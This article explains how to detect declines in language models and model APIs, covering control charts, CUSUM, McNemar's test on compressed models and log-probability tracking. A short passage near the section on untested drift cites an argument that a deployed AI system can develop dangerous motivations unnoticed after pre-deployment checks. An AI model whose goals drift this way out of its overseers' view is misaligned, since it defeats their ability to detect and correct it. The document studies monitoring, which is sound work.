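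DailyBench, which Jacob Phillips started in 2025, repeatedly tested five model APIs with HELM Lite, a shortened version of a broad benchmark. It stopped after 40 days because it was too expensive, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). An earlier paper from the same group, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), concluded that most model updates go unmonitored because regular audits cost too much.

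A smaller benchmark makes it affordable to test a model every day. *GardenBench* (2026) is a lightweight benchmark designed for daily use. In its first trial, from 20 to 28 July 2026, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell slightly between 26 and 27 July, and on 29 July OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. The timing is only suggestive, because chance often produces a slight dip between two days and this dip was linked to the announcement only after the fact. A cheap test still needs as many scores as an expensive one to detect a drop of the same size, unless its scores vary less.

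## A slow decline that stays below the alert threshold

Suppose a tracker runs 50 tasks a day, or 350 a week, on a model that passes 60% of them at first. If the pass rate then falls by half a percentage point a week, it reaches 47% after half a year. Some common alert rules raise hardly more alarms for this model than for one that hasn't changed, depending largely on which baseline the tester uses.

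### Fixed and moving baselines

One simple rule compares each week with the week before. A week's average has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the difference between two weeks is significant at the 5% level only if it exceeds

1.96 × √(2 × 0.24 / 350) ≈ 7.3 points

The true difference between neighbouring weeks is always half a point. This raises the weekly chance of an alarm from 5.0% to 5.2%, and in more than a third of those alarms the score will have gone up. Over 25 comparisons, the tester can expect 1.3 alarms from the declining model and 1.25 from an unchanged one. Detecting a half-point difference with 80% power would take about 150,000 tasks a week.

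When the tester compares each week's score with a fixed baseline, the losses add up. If the tester knows the original 60% exactly, the alert threshold is 5.1 points lower, at 54.9%. The expected score is 55.0% in week 10 and falls below the threshold in week 11, at 54.5%. An alarm usually comes sooner, because the tester checks every week and one unlucky result is enough to trigger it. The chance of an alarm is about 50% by week 6 and 93% by week 10. However, an unchanged model also has a 14% chance of triggering an alarm within six weeks, so one early alarm is weak evidence of a decline.

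If the baseline is an average of four earlier weeks, the alert threshold moves to 5.7 points and the expected score crosses it in week 12. This is a small drawback compared with the benefit of keeping the baseline fixed.

Now suppose the tester compares each week with the average of the four weeks just before it. As the model declines, so does the baseline. For a loss of r points a week and a baseline of k weeks, the expected gap between the two settles at

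r × (k + 1) / 2

which is 1.25 points here. In week 26 the model passes 47% of its tasks and the baseline is about 48.3%, so a loss of 13 points looks like a loss of 1.25. The alarm line is again 5.7 points away, and the chance of an alarm stays at about 7% a week however long the decline lasts. For the expected gap to reach the alarm line, the baseline would have to cover about 20 weeks.

The public tracker AI Stupid Level offers to email users when a model's coding score is five points lower than it was a week earlier. This alert can catch a sudden failure, but a model that loses half a point a week could lose all its ability without triggering it, except by chance.

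Moving baselines are popular because they adjust automatically to a new model version or a harder set of tasks. A tester can keep this convenience and leave a gap between the two periods being compared. If the latest four weeks are compared with the four weeks that ended eight weeks earlier, the expected difference is 4.0 points, which is above the alert threshold of 3.6.

### Shewhart's chart and the weighted average

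Factories have had the same problem for a century, with machines that slowly go out of adjustment. The physicist Walter Shewhart's control chart, from the 1920s, uses a fixed baseline μ₀ and raises an alarm when the average of n measurements satisfies

|average − μ₀| > 3σ/√n

Here the line is 7.9 points from the baseline. An unchanged model crosses it about once every 370 weeks, compared with once every 20 weeks under the 1.96 rule. But the declining model's expected score doesn't reach it until week 16, after a loss of 8 points. Each decision also uses only the latest week's score, so even ten scores in a row just above the line don't trigger an alert. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) call this weakness information loss in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*.

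The exponentially weighted moving average, which Ross and colleagues used to detect concept drift, keeps some of that information. Each new score x updates the average z to λx + (1 − λ) × previous z, and the alarm goes off when z is more than L × (σ/√n) × √(λ/(2 − λ)) from the baseline. This alarm line is slightly closer to the baseline during the first few weeks, when z varies less. A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, uses λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, which gives one false alarm every 465 observations on average. With weekly averages, these values put the line only 2.6 points from the baseline. During a steady decline, z lags about four weeks behind the model, but it crosses the line in week 9, seven weeks before Shewhart's chart does.

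### Page's cumulative sum

The British statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, in 1954. It keeps a running total of how far the scores fall short of the baseline. A plain total won't do, because chance alone carries it further and further from zero as the weeks pass. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains Page's two remedies. He subtracted an allowance k from each shortfall, so that the total tends to sink while nothing is wrong, and he reset the total to zero whenever it became negative. For a decline, the update is

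S = max(0, previous S + (μ₀ − x) − k)

and the alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold h. The best k is half the drop that the tester most wants to detect. Suppose the tester chooses a drop of one standard error, 2.6 points, so that k is 1.3. If each week's score is exactly what one would expect, the sums are:

| Week | Score | Shortfall from 60% | Shortfall minus 1.3 | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
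| 1 | 59.5 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 59.0 | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 58.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 58.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 57.5 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 57.0 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| 7 | 56.5 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| 8 | 56.0 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| 9 | 55.5 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 11.9 |
| 10 | 55.0 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 15.6 |

Based on Bourazas's table of thresholds, setting h to 7.5 points gives one false alarm every 100 weeks, and S passes this threshold in week 8. The textbook's standard choice is five standard errors, or 13.1 points. With a second sum to detect improvements, this gives one false alarm every 465 weeks, and S passes it in week 10. The score that week is 55.0%, still not low enough to trigger the fixed-baseline rule, which gives one false alarm every 20 weeks.

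Noise in real scores narrows the gap between the charts' average detection times. Consider the case where a CUSUM and a Shewhart chart both test only for drops, and each averages one false alarm every 100 weeks. I calculate from the normal approximation that CUSUM raises an alarm after about 7 weeks of decline on average, and the Shewhart chart after about 8. CUSUM has a bigger advantage in avoiding long delays, with no alarm after ten weeks of decline about 4% of the time, compared with about 22% for the Shewhart chart.

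CUSUM also gives a rough date for the change: the first week after S was last at zero. In the table that is week 3, two weeks late. The textbook's formula for the current level subtracts k and the average weekly growth of S from the baseline. At the alarm in week 8 it gives 60 − 1.3 − 8.7/6, or about 57.3%, but the model has already fallen to 56%. The formula overestimates the level during a decline because it assumes that the level has been constant since the change.

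### Delays at the same average run length

A chart can always react faster if the tester accepts more false alarms, so a fair comparison holds the average run length fixed. The textbook gives Shewhart's chart a run length of 370 and CUSUM one of 465. Bourazas includes a formula by the statistician David Siegmund for adjusting the threshold, and lowering h from 5 to about 4.77 standard errors brings CUSUM down to 370 as well. The last column contains estimates for that threshold, and the other columns contain the textbook's figures. All delays are for a sudden shift that then persists:

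| Shift, in standard errors | Shewhart | Weighted average, λ = 0.4 | CUSUM, h = 5 | CUSUM, h = 4.77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 370 | 370 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 58 | 38 | 35 |
| 1 | 44 | 13 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

In the running example, one standard error is 2.6 points. If the pass rate drops by that much and stays there, Shewhart's chart takes 44 weeks on average to detect it, and CUSUM takes 10. For a drop of nearly 8 points, Shewhart's chart is slightly faster. Both Bourazas and the textbook therefore mention running both charts together.

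A tester who doubts that a repair worked can also speed up CUSUM by restarting the sum at h/2 instead of zero, as James Lucas and Ronald Crosier suggested in 1982. With h = 5, this cuts the delay in detecting a shift of one standard error from 10.4 observations to 6.4 and reduces the average run length before a false alarm only from 465 to 430.

These run lengths assume independent observations. If bad days tend to follow bad days, for example because the servers stay busy, false alarms become much more frequent. In an example from Bourazas, a CUSUM designed to raise one false alarm every 200 observations raises one every 38 when neighbouring observations have a correlation of 0.5. The usual remedy is to predict each score from the previous ones and apply CUSUM to the prediction errors.

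### Updating after every task

The tester can update CUSUM after each task instead of waiting for a weekly average. In its general form, CUSUM adds the logarithm of a likelihood ratio after each observation, which is the probability of that observation if the change has happened divided by its probability if it hasn't. For a drop from 60% to 55%, a failed task adds ln(0.45/0.40), or 0.118, and a passed task subtracts 0.087. The sum tends to fall while the pass rate is above about 57.5%, halfway between the two levels, and to rise when it is below.

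Let D be the drop divided by the standard deviation of a single score, and let b be the alarm threshold for this sum. For small drops, the sum behaves much like Brownian motion, a continuous random path. Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential change detection revisited*, gives formulas for that case:

average run length = (2/D²) × (eᵇ − b − 1)

average delay = (2/D²) × (e⁻ᵇ + b − 1)

Suppose the tester runs 50 tasks a day and accepts one false alarm every 10,000 tasks, or 200 days. For a five-point drop, D is 0.05/0.49, or about 0.102, and 2/D² is 192. The first formula then gives a threshold of 4.05, and the second gives the delay. For three sizes of drop, with a separate chart designed for each:

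| True drop | Threshold b | Average delay, tasks | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 4.05 | 590 | 12 |
| 2 points | 2.47 | 1,860 | 37 |
| 1 point | 1.53 | 3,580 | 72 |

The average run length before a false alarm grows exponentially with the threshold b, while the detection delay grows roughly in proportion to b, so for large drops, making false alarms rarer adds little delay. For small drops the threshold is low, so an alarm is weaker evidence of a change. In the 37 days it takes to detect a two-point drop, an unchanged model has roughly a one in six chance of triggering an alarm too. Even with a long average run length, CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm if monitoring continues, whereas an anytime-valid test limits the probability of ever raising one.

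The tester has to choose in advance what size of drop to design the chart for, but a wrong guess delays detection fairly little here. A chart designed for a five-point drop needs about 2,100 tasks to detect a two-point drop, instead of 1,860. A chart designed for a two-point drop needs about 670 to detect a five-point drop, instead of 590. The adaptive window ADWIN needed about 3,900 tasks to detect a five-point drop after 10,000 stable scores. CUSUM is much faster partly because the tester gives it the exact baseline.

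### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Page designed CUSUM by intuition, and the proofs came later. In 1971 the Caltech mathematician Gary Lorden proved that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal, meaning that the ratio of its delay to the shortest possible delay approaches one as the required average run length grows. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) attributes much of Lorden's early work on detecting changes to collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal for any required average run length, meaning that no rule with at least that run length has a shorter average delay in the worst case.

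"Worst case" here covers both the date of the change and the scores before it. The delay is longest when the change comes while the sum is at zero, which happens when the model has recently been doing well. Some statisticians find this measure too pessimistic. Moustakides replies that the milder measures assume the date of the change is unrelated to earlier scores, which often isn't true. It may well not be true of AI models, since a company that sees good scores might decide to switch to a cheaper version.

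The proof also assumes that scores are independent and that they follow one known distribution before the change and another known distribution after it. A gradual decline violates the last assumption because the distribution keeps changing. In the running example, the pass rate is 59.5% in the first week, 59.0% in the second and 55.0% in the tenth, so no single distribution after the change can be used in the likelihood ratio. CUSUM still detects the decline, as the table of sums shows, but the theorem no longer rules out a faster method.

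In *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*, Xie, Moustakides and Xie (2022) remove the need to know the size of the change in advance. Their version of CUSUM estimates the new level from a window of recent observations and uses that estimate in the likelihood ratio. They prove that it is optimal in Lorden's asymptotic sense, but the proof still requires the new level to stay constant after the change, so it doesn't cover a slow decline either.

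### A Page-Hinkley test on daily scores

The tracker AI Stupid Level uses the Page-Hinkley test, which is related to CUSUM. It runs separate detectors for coding, reasoning and tool use on each of 25 models, 75 in all. Each day, a detector takes the running mean of the daily median scores, subtracts that day's median and a tolerance of 0.01, and adds the result to a total. For coding and reasoning, it raises an alarm when the total is 0.30 above its lowest point so far. For tool use, the total has to be 0.50 above its lowest point on three daily runs in a row. The company chose these values by trying different ones on its past scores.

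If 0.01 means one point on a 100-point scale, a sudden five-point drop after 30 stable days would set off the coding detector in about ten days, ignoring chance. A decline of half a point a week would take about 54 days to set it off, by which time the model would have lost nearly four points. With a fixed baseline, it would take about 43 days. The running mean falls along with the model's scores, which delays the alarm, but it falls too slowly to prevent it.

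Restarts are a bigger weakness. A detector restarts whenever the company changes its test configuration, and any loss up to that point becomes part of the new baseline. If this happened every six weeks, the half-point decline might never trigger an alert.

On 8 November 2026, none of the 75 detectors showed an alarm. With so many detectors, this is some evidence that the thresholds aren't too sensitive. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* points out that even small false-alarm rates add up when a company monitors many things continuously, and 75 independent detectors with a run length of 370 days each would produce a false alarm about every five days. The lack of alarms is weaker evidence that no model was getting worse, because the company guarantees only that each detector has at least ten days of data, and a slow decline takes much longer than that to show.

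The tracker has a separate hourly check for sudden failures, which looks for a fall of at least 12 points. When the company inserted 22 falls from 100 to 50 into its past data, this check detected all of them, with a median delay of four hours. This design matches the textbook advice to pair a fast rule for large changes with a cumulative rule for small ones.

### Drift that the tests don't measure

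All these charts can detect a decline only in what the tester scores. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal argued in 2025 that this is a problem for developers who correct drift whenever they find it, because the corrections remove the drift that the measurements detect while other kinds of drift can keep accumulating.

Suppose a model loses half a point a week on the tested tasks and also on a group of untested tasks. The developer uses the CUSUM chart with a threshold of 13.1 points, gets an alarm in week 10 and retrains the model until it passes 60% of the tested tasks again. After 50 weeks and five such repairs, the tested score has never been more than about five points below its baseline. If the repairs did nothing for the untested tasks, the model has lost 25 points on those, but the chart shows only declines that were successfully repaired.

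How serious this is depends on how far the repairs carry over. If both losses have the same cause and the developer removes it, the untested tasks recover too. Suppose each repair restores a share c of the loss on them. The loss just before each repair then approaches

5 / c points

With c at 80% it levels off at 6.25 points, and with c at 50% at 10 points. It grows without limit only when c is zero. The value of c may be low when the developer retrains on tasks like the ones in the test, since that can raise the test score without fixing the cause. Restoring a saved copy of the original model should undo every change in the model itself, including any improvements made since.

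The argument also holds only if the undetected drift keeps going in one direction. If the untested score instead moves up or down by half a point at random each week, the typical net change after 50 weeks is 0.5 × √50, or about 3.5 points rather than 25. Steady drift in one direction is plausible in some cases, such as when a company keeps making its model cheaper to run, but we can't assume it for every behaviour.

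A developer can check for the problem by keeping some tests in reserve and never using them to guide repairs. If the reserved scores fall while the regular ones stay level, the repairs aren't carrying over to the reserved tests. I think this is the most useful reply to the argument, but it is only partial, because the reserved tests also cover only behaviours that somebody thought of.

Drift can also go undetected because of when a model is tested. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that an AI system with largely benign motivations at the start can develop dangerous ones while it is in use. Companies commonly assess a model's motivations before they deploy it. Such an assessment could be accurate at the time and still miss a later change, because the company would have a good baseline but no later scores to compare with it.

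## Comparing the same questions before and after: tests for compressed models

A company that makes its model cheaper to run usually still has the old version, so it can ask both the same questions and see which answers changed. This takes far fewer questions than comparing two separate averages. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) built such a test at Amazon and tried it on compressed models in *When LLMs get significantly worse*.

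The usual way to compress a model is quantization, which stores its weights (the numbers it learned in training) with fewer bits. In measurements collected in *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam, 2026), going from 16 bits per weight to 4 cut the memory of a 14-billion-parameter model from 28 gigabytes to about 10 and doubled its speed when it handled one request at a time.

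Rounding a model's weights changes all its calculations slightly. Often the model still picks the same words, and when it picks different ones, the new answer may be just as good. Coarser rounding loses more information and is more likely to do harm, but nobody can tell how much harm it does without testing.

### Why harmless changes alter some answers

Changes that shouldn't affect a model's answers, such as moving it to a different chip, can do so even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable word. Computers round after each addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions, which these changes can alter.

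Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example of how the order of additions can change a result in BF16, a common 16-bit number format. Just above 1, BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds to 1, and then adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1. The order of additions inside a chip depends on how many chips share the work and how many requests they process together.

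Such tiny differences matter when two words are almost equally probable. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that word on. Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on a short mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 points across the combinations, but it didn't vary when the model used 32-bit arithmetic.

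Changes in wording are very common. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du and Khan, 2026), switching between two 16-bit formats changed 49% to 100% of the outputs, depending on the model and benchmark. The effect can also be erratic. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one prompt gave a different answer in a batch of 8 identical prompts, but not in batches of 32 or 128.

Scores change less often than wording. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice with the same command, 331 of 25,282 scores changed. All but three were on MATH, where the model writes out a solution and an early difference can grow over many words. Switching the chips or the software changed up to 2.8% of scores. Changed answers alone therefore don't show that a model got worse. But numerical noise should produce about as many gains as losses, and in the repeated run 163 answers went from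 right to wrong and 168 from wrong to right.

### McNemar's test step by step

The psychologist Quinn McNemar published a test for this situation in 1947. Suppose a tester puts 1,000 questions to a model before and after compression, and its accuracy falls from 60% to 58%:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 570 | 30 |
| Wrong before | 10 | 390 |

1. Set aside the 960 questions with the same score both times, because they add nothing to the difference between the averages.
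2. Count the losses, b = 30, and the gains, c = 10.
3. If the two versions are equally good, each of the 40 changed answers is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. The expected number of losses is 20, with a standard deviation of √40/2, or 3.16.
4. The observed 30 losses are 10 more than expected, so z = 10/3.16 ≈ 3.2. The same value comes from (b − c)/√(b + c).

McNemar's *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions* (1947) gave a chi-square form of the test, which uses the square of this z. Kübler and colleagues instead calculate the exact probability of at least 30 heads in 40 tosses, which is 0.11%. Their test is one-sided because they look only for losses.

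If a tester treats the results as two separate samples, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points. The two-point drop then has a z-value of 0.9, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Where the extra precision comes from

The variance of a difference between two scores is

Var(before − after) = Var(before) + Var(after) − 2 × Cov(before, after)

The covariance measures how far the two scores rise and fall together. For scores of 0 and 1, it is the share of questions that both versions get right minus the product of their accuracies:

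0.570 − 0.60 × 0.58 = 0.222

The variance per question is then 0.240 + 0.2436 − 2 × 0.222, or about 0.040. Treating the samples as separate leaves out the last term and gives 0.484, about twelve times as much. The subtraction removes the variation in question difficulty that both versions share.

What remains is almost exactly the share of changed answers, which was 4%. If f is that share and δ the true drop, the usual sample-size formula becomes

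n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × f / δ²

Detecting a two-point drop when 4% of answers change takes about 785 questions, compared with about 9,400 in each of two separate samples. But if the compressed model had 110 losses and 90 gains on 1,000 questions, the drop would still be two points and z would be only 1.4. The number of questions needed therefore depends on how many answers change, which the tester may not know in advance.

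The choice of test can change the conclusion. *Compress and Forget* (Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati, 2026) compared a small model before and after 8-bit compression on questions about a value that the prompt had repeatedly updated. Accuracy fell from 61.8% to 57.6%, with 35 answers changing from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right. McNemar's test, which pairs the two answers to each question, gave a p-value of 0.004, while a test that ignored the pairing gave 0.197.

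Published results often omit the number of changed answers, which this test requires. Kadvani and colleagues found no source that reported it, so they compared each loss with the standard error of a single run. By that measure, a loss of 0.77 points on the 14,042 questions of the knowledge test MMLU is about two standard errors. If 10% of the answers changed, however, the paired standard error is 0.27 points, and the same loss is nearly three standard errors. Some losses that look like noise may therefore be real.

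### Which compressed models got worse

Kübler and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion and Mistral Small 3.1 with 24 billion. They used six benchmarks of very different sizes:

- MMLU-Pro, 12,032 questions
- BBH, 5,761
- MATH, 5,000
- GPQA, 1,192
- MuSR, 756
- IFEval, 541

They left out MATH for the 70-billion model because the scoring software couldn't read its answers properly, which left 20,282 questions.

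The p-values below come from McNemar's test on all the questions together. In the last column, a model counts as worse if the p-value from this test or from either of two other tests is below 5%. The "KV cache" is the model's stored record of the text so far.

| Model and change | Loss, points | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | p-value | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, 4-bit weights | 1.73 | 1,816 | 1,378 | < 0.0001 | yes |
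| Llama 8B, 8-bit KV cache | 0.79 | 1,241 | 1,042 | < 0.0001 | yes |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit integers, weights only | 0.11 | 577 | 549 | 0.21 | yes |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit floating point, dynamic | 0.05 | 964 | 952 | 0.40 | no |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit integers | 0.02 | 946 | 941 | 0.46 | no |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit floating point | −0.04 | 1,095 | 1,106 | 0.60 | no |
| Llama 70B, 4-bit weights | 39.46 | 9,383 | 1,380 | < 0.0001 | yes |
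| Llama 70B, 8-bit integers | 0.61 | 485 | 362 | < 0.0001 | yes |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit KV cache | 0.29 | 453 | 395 | 0.025 | yes |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit floating point, dynamic | 0.20 | 346 | 306 | 0.063 | no |
| Mistral, 4-bit weights | 0.87 | 1,454 | 1,235 | < 0.0001 | yes |
| Mistral, 8-bit floating point, dynamic | 0.09 | 875 | 853 | 0.31 | no |

The tests also flagged a 2.59-point loss in a version of the basic Llama 8B with many of its weights removed. They flagged none of the four changes that should be harmless: a repeated run, different software, a single chip and an older type of chip. The 39-point loss probably came from a fault in the serving software, since the same compressed model did much better in other software.

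None of the four models with weights in 8-bit floating point was flagged. This fits the finding of *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2024) that the format is essentially lossless, but doesn't prove that finding, because the 95% interval for Llama 70B runs from a gain of 0.05 points to a loss of 0.44.

Simpler rules did worse. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) treated accuracy differences of up to two points as negligible and argued for counting changed answers instead, treating 5% or more as significant. A two-point limit would have missed six of the eight flagged models. The 5% rule would have flagged Llama 8B in 8-bit floating point, where 8.7% of answers changed but slightly more went from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

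### Combining several benchmarks

A model can lose on one benchmark and gain on another, so the tester needs a way to reach one decision. Kübler and colleagues propose three:

- **The pooled test** adds up the losses and gains from all benchmarks and applies McNemar's test once. It works best when compression does similar harm everywhere. Large benchmarks dominate, and MMLU-Pro alone supplies nearly half of the questions.
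- **The max drop test** calculates z for each benchmark and keeps the largest. To allow for having picked the worst of six, it simulates coin tosses for all the changed answers many times and counts how often the largest simulated z is at least as high. It works best when the harm is confined to one benchmark.
- **Fisher's method** calculates a p-value for each benchmark and adds up −2 × ln(p). If nothing has changed, the sum follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom per benchmark. It assumes that the benchmarks give independent evidence, and it is a compromise when the tester doesn't know how widely the harm has spread.

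The three tests give different results for Llama 8B when only its weights are converted to 8-bit integers. The pooled test detects no decline, but the model had 17 losses and 4 gains on GPQA, which lowers the other two p-values to about 0.013. The paper's rule therefore counts this model as worse, although the paper doesn't mention the case when discussing its results. The harm could be real and limited to GPQA, but 21 changed answers are little evidence.

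Raising an alarm when any of three tests gives a p-value below 0.05 can produce false alarms up to 15% of the time, though the rate was lower in the paper's simulations. This matters for the paper's most striking result, a 0.3-point loss for Llama 70B with an 8-bit KV cache. The loss has a z-value of about 0.6 if the scores before and after are treated as separate samples, and 2.0 if they are paired by question. The three tests give p-values of 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. Kübler and colleagues conclude that a tester can confidently attribute a loss this small to real degradation.

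"Confidently" is too strong, because multiplying the smallest p-value by three, to allow for the three tests, gives 0.075. The paper also tested 13 compressed models, and if all of them had been harmless, the pooled test alone would have flagged at least one about half the time. *GHOST-Q* (2026) applied McNemar's test to compressed models that read images and adjusted for its 36 comparisons with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. With the same correction on the 13 pooled p-values, the 0.3-point loss is still narrowly significant, with a p-value of 0.0251 against a limit of 0.0269.

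The loss is probably real, since the same change clearly harmed the smaller Llama. But even with 20,282 questions, the pooled test would detect a true loss of 0.3 points only about two-thirds of the time.

### Repeated runs

Most of these answers came from models at temperature zero. With ordinary random sampling, many more answers change by chance. In Miller's illustration, where the model's chances of passing each question are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a third of the scores change between two runs of the same model. With 1,000 questions, the paired standard error is then 1.8 points. A two-point drop has a z-value of only 1.1, compared with 0.9 for separate samples, so pairing helps very little.

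Averaging several runs per question removes much of this noise. If compression lowers the chance of passing by about the same amount on every question, ten runs per version cut the standard error to 0.6 points and raise z to 3.5. Repeated runs help less if the effect varies between questions. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, increasing the runs per question from one to ten reduces the minimum detectable change from 13.2 points to 7.5.

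Pairing and averaging work best together. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives typical figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of the problems, a difference must reach 11 points to be significant with separate samples. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to 2 to 4 points.

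Counting the repeats as extra questions would again overstate the precision. Ten identical runs would turn the 30 losses and 10 gains into 300 and 100 and raise z from 3.2 to 10 without any new evidence. Kübler and colleagues therefore average the scores for each question first. They then randomly swap or keep the two versions' averages on each question, recalculate the overall difference and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of these recalculated differences that show a loss at least as large as the observed one.

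They used this method on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, with 24 runs per question. An 8-bit KV cache lowered the model's score by 0.16 points, which wasn't significant, and rerunning the original model changed the score by 0.47 points. Cutting the longest text the model could handle from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 lowered the score by 7 points, which the test clearly detected.

Repeated runs can also show which questions to leave out. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 8B ten times on MMLU-Pro with a little randomness and removed the questions whose scores never changed. This shortened the benchmark by over 40% but kept 86% of the changed answers for the 4-bit model. The shorter set needs less compute to detect harm, but its average no longer measures accuracy on MMLU-Pro.

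### Saved answers and other questions

All of this requires the old version's score on every question. If someone has only the two averages, say 60% and 58% on the same 1,000 questions, the number of changed answers could be anything from 20, which gives a z of 4.5, to 820, which gives a z of 0.7. A company may withdraw the old model before its customers think of testing it, so they need to save the answers, or at least the score for each question, while the model is still available.

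A clear result on one set of questions can also fail to hold for others. In Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati's study, 4-bit compression lowered the overall accuracy of one model, Qwen 2.5, only from 97.6% to 96.5%. On questions about words that the prompt had updated 64 times, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 68.3%, as it lost 40 correct answers and gained 2. Another model, Phi-3.5, improved overall from 57.2% to 59.5% but got worse at one group of these word questions. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu and Semenova, 2026) reports a similar pattern in tests of social bias, where the overall score could stay stable while results for different demographic groups shifted greatly in opposite directions.

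## Measuring token probabilities instead of scores: tracking changes in model APIs

A company that compresses its own model knows when the change happened and can test both versions. A customer who can reach a model only through a provider's API doesn't know whether or when it has changed, because the provider can alter the weights, the hidden instructions or the servers without changing the model's name.

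The provider's own labels are little help in detecting changes. OpenAI used to return a code with each answer, called the system fingerprint, that was supposed to identify the setup behind it. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent one fixed prompt 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026. A dated version of GPT-4o returned 37 different codes, the fewest of the six, and another name returned 223. A customer who treated every new code as a change would have been alerted constantly. OpenAI now lists the field as deprecated.

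The customer therefore has to measure the model's behaviour. Benchmarks can do this, but running them every day is expensive.

### Less noise instead of more samples

The number of samples needed to detect a change depends on σ/δ, the noise in one measurement divided by the size of the change. To detect a change, a tester can collect more scores or measure something with a smaller σ/δ.

Suppose an update raises the probability that a model starts its answer to some prompt with "Yes" from 50% to 52%. A tester who sees only the answers needs about 9,800 of them from each version to detect this with 80% power. Some APIs also return the natural logarithm of this probability, called the log probability, which here rises by 0.039, from −0.693 to −0.654. If numerical noise typically moves the reported value by 0.04 from one request to the next, about 16 requests to each version are enough.

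### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, worked with ordinary text, which every API returns. Their test compares the API's answers with answers from a reference, such as published weights that the tester runs, or the same API at an earlier date:

1. Collect several answers to each prompt from the reference and from the API.
2. For any two answers to the same prompt, count the positions where both have the same token. This count is their similarity.
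3. Calculate the average similarity within the reference answers, within the API's answers, and between the two groups.
4. Add the two averages from within the groups and subtract twice the average from between them. The result is a distance, called the maximum mean discrepancy.
5. Shuffle the answers between the two groups many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one.

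Suppose the old model answers a prompt with "Yes" 80% of the time and the new model does so 60% of the time, and both otherwise answer "No". Two old answers match 68% of the time, two new answers 52%, and an old and a new answer 56%. The distance is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. If the model had not changed, the distance would be zero on average.

The definition of similarity determines what the test can detect. If two answers count as similar only when both are correct, the distance on each prompt is the squared difference between the two pass rates. Comparing scores question by question is therefore a special case of this test. It is a coarse one, because two models can be right equally often and still write very different answers.

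With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that had been quantized or watermarked. It was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one provider) that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each test cost less than $1. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

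Passing the test doesn't prove that the provider serves the right model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to unofficial resellers, notes that the test covers only the samples the tester collected.

### Tracking log probabilities

Chauvin and colleagues reduced the prompt to the letter "x" and the answer to a single token. APIs that support log probabilities return them for the 5 to 20 most probable tokens, so even this tiny request gives several precise numbers. The tester averages each token's log probability over a set of old requests and a set of new ones, and calculates

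S = average over all tokens of |old average − new average|

A token missing from a reply gets the lowest value in that reply. Taking absolute values keeps rises and falls from cancelling out. As before, shuffling the requests between the two sets gives a p-value.

To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark of small changes to open models. It contains 58 altered copies of each model, made by fine-tuning the model for 1 to 512 steps, removing some of its weights, or adding random noise to the weights. They rated each method by its ROC AUC, the probability that the method gives a higher reading when comparing the original with an altered copy than when comparing the original with itself. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

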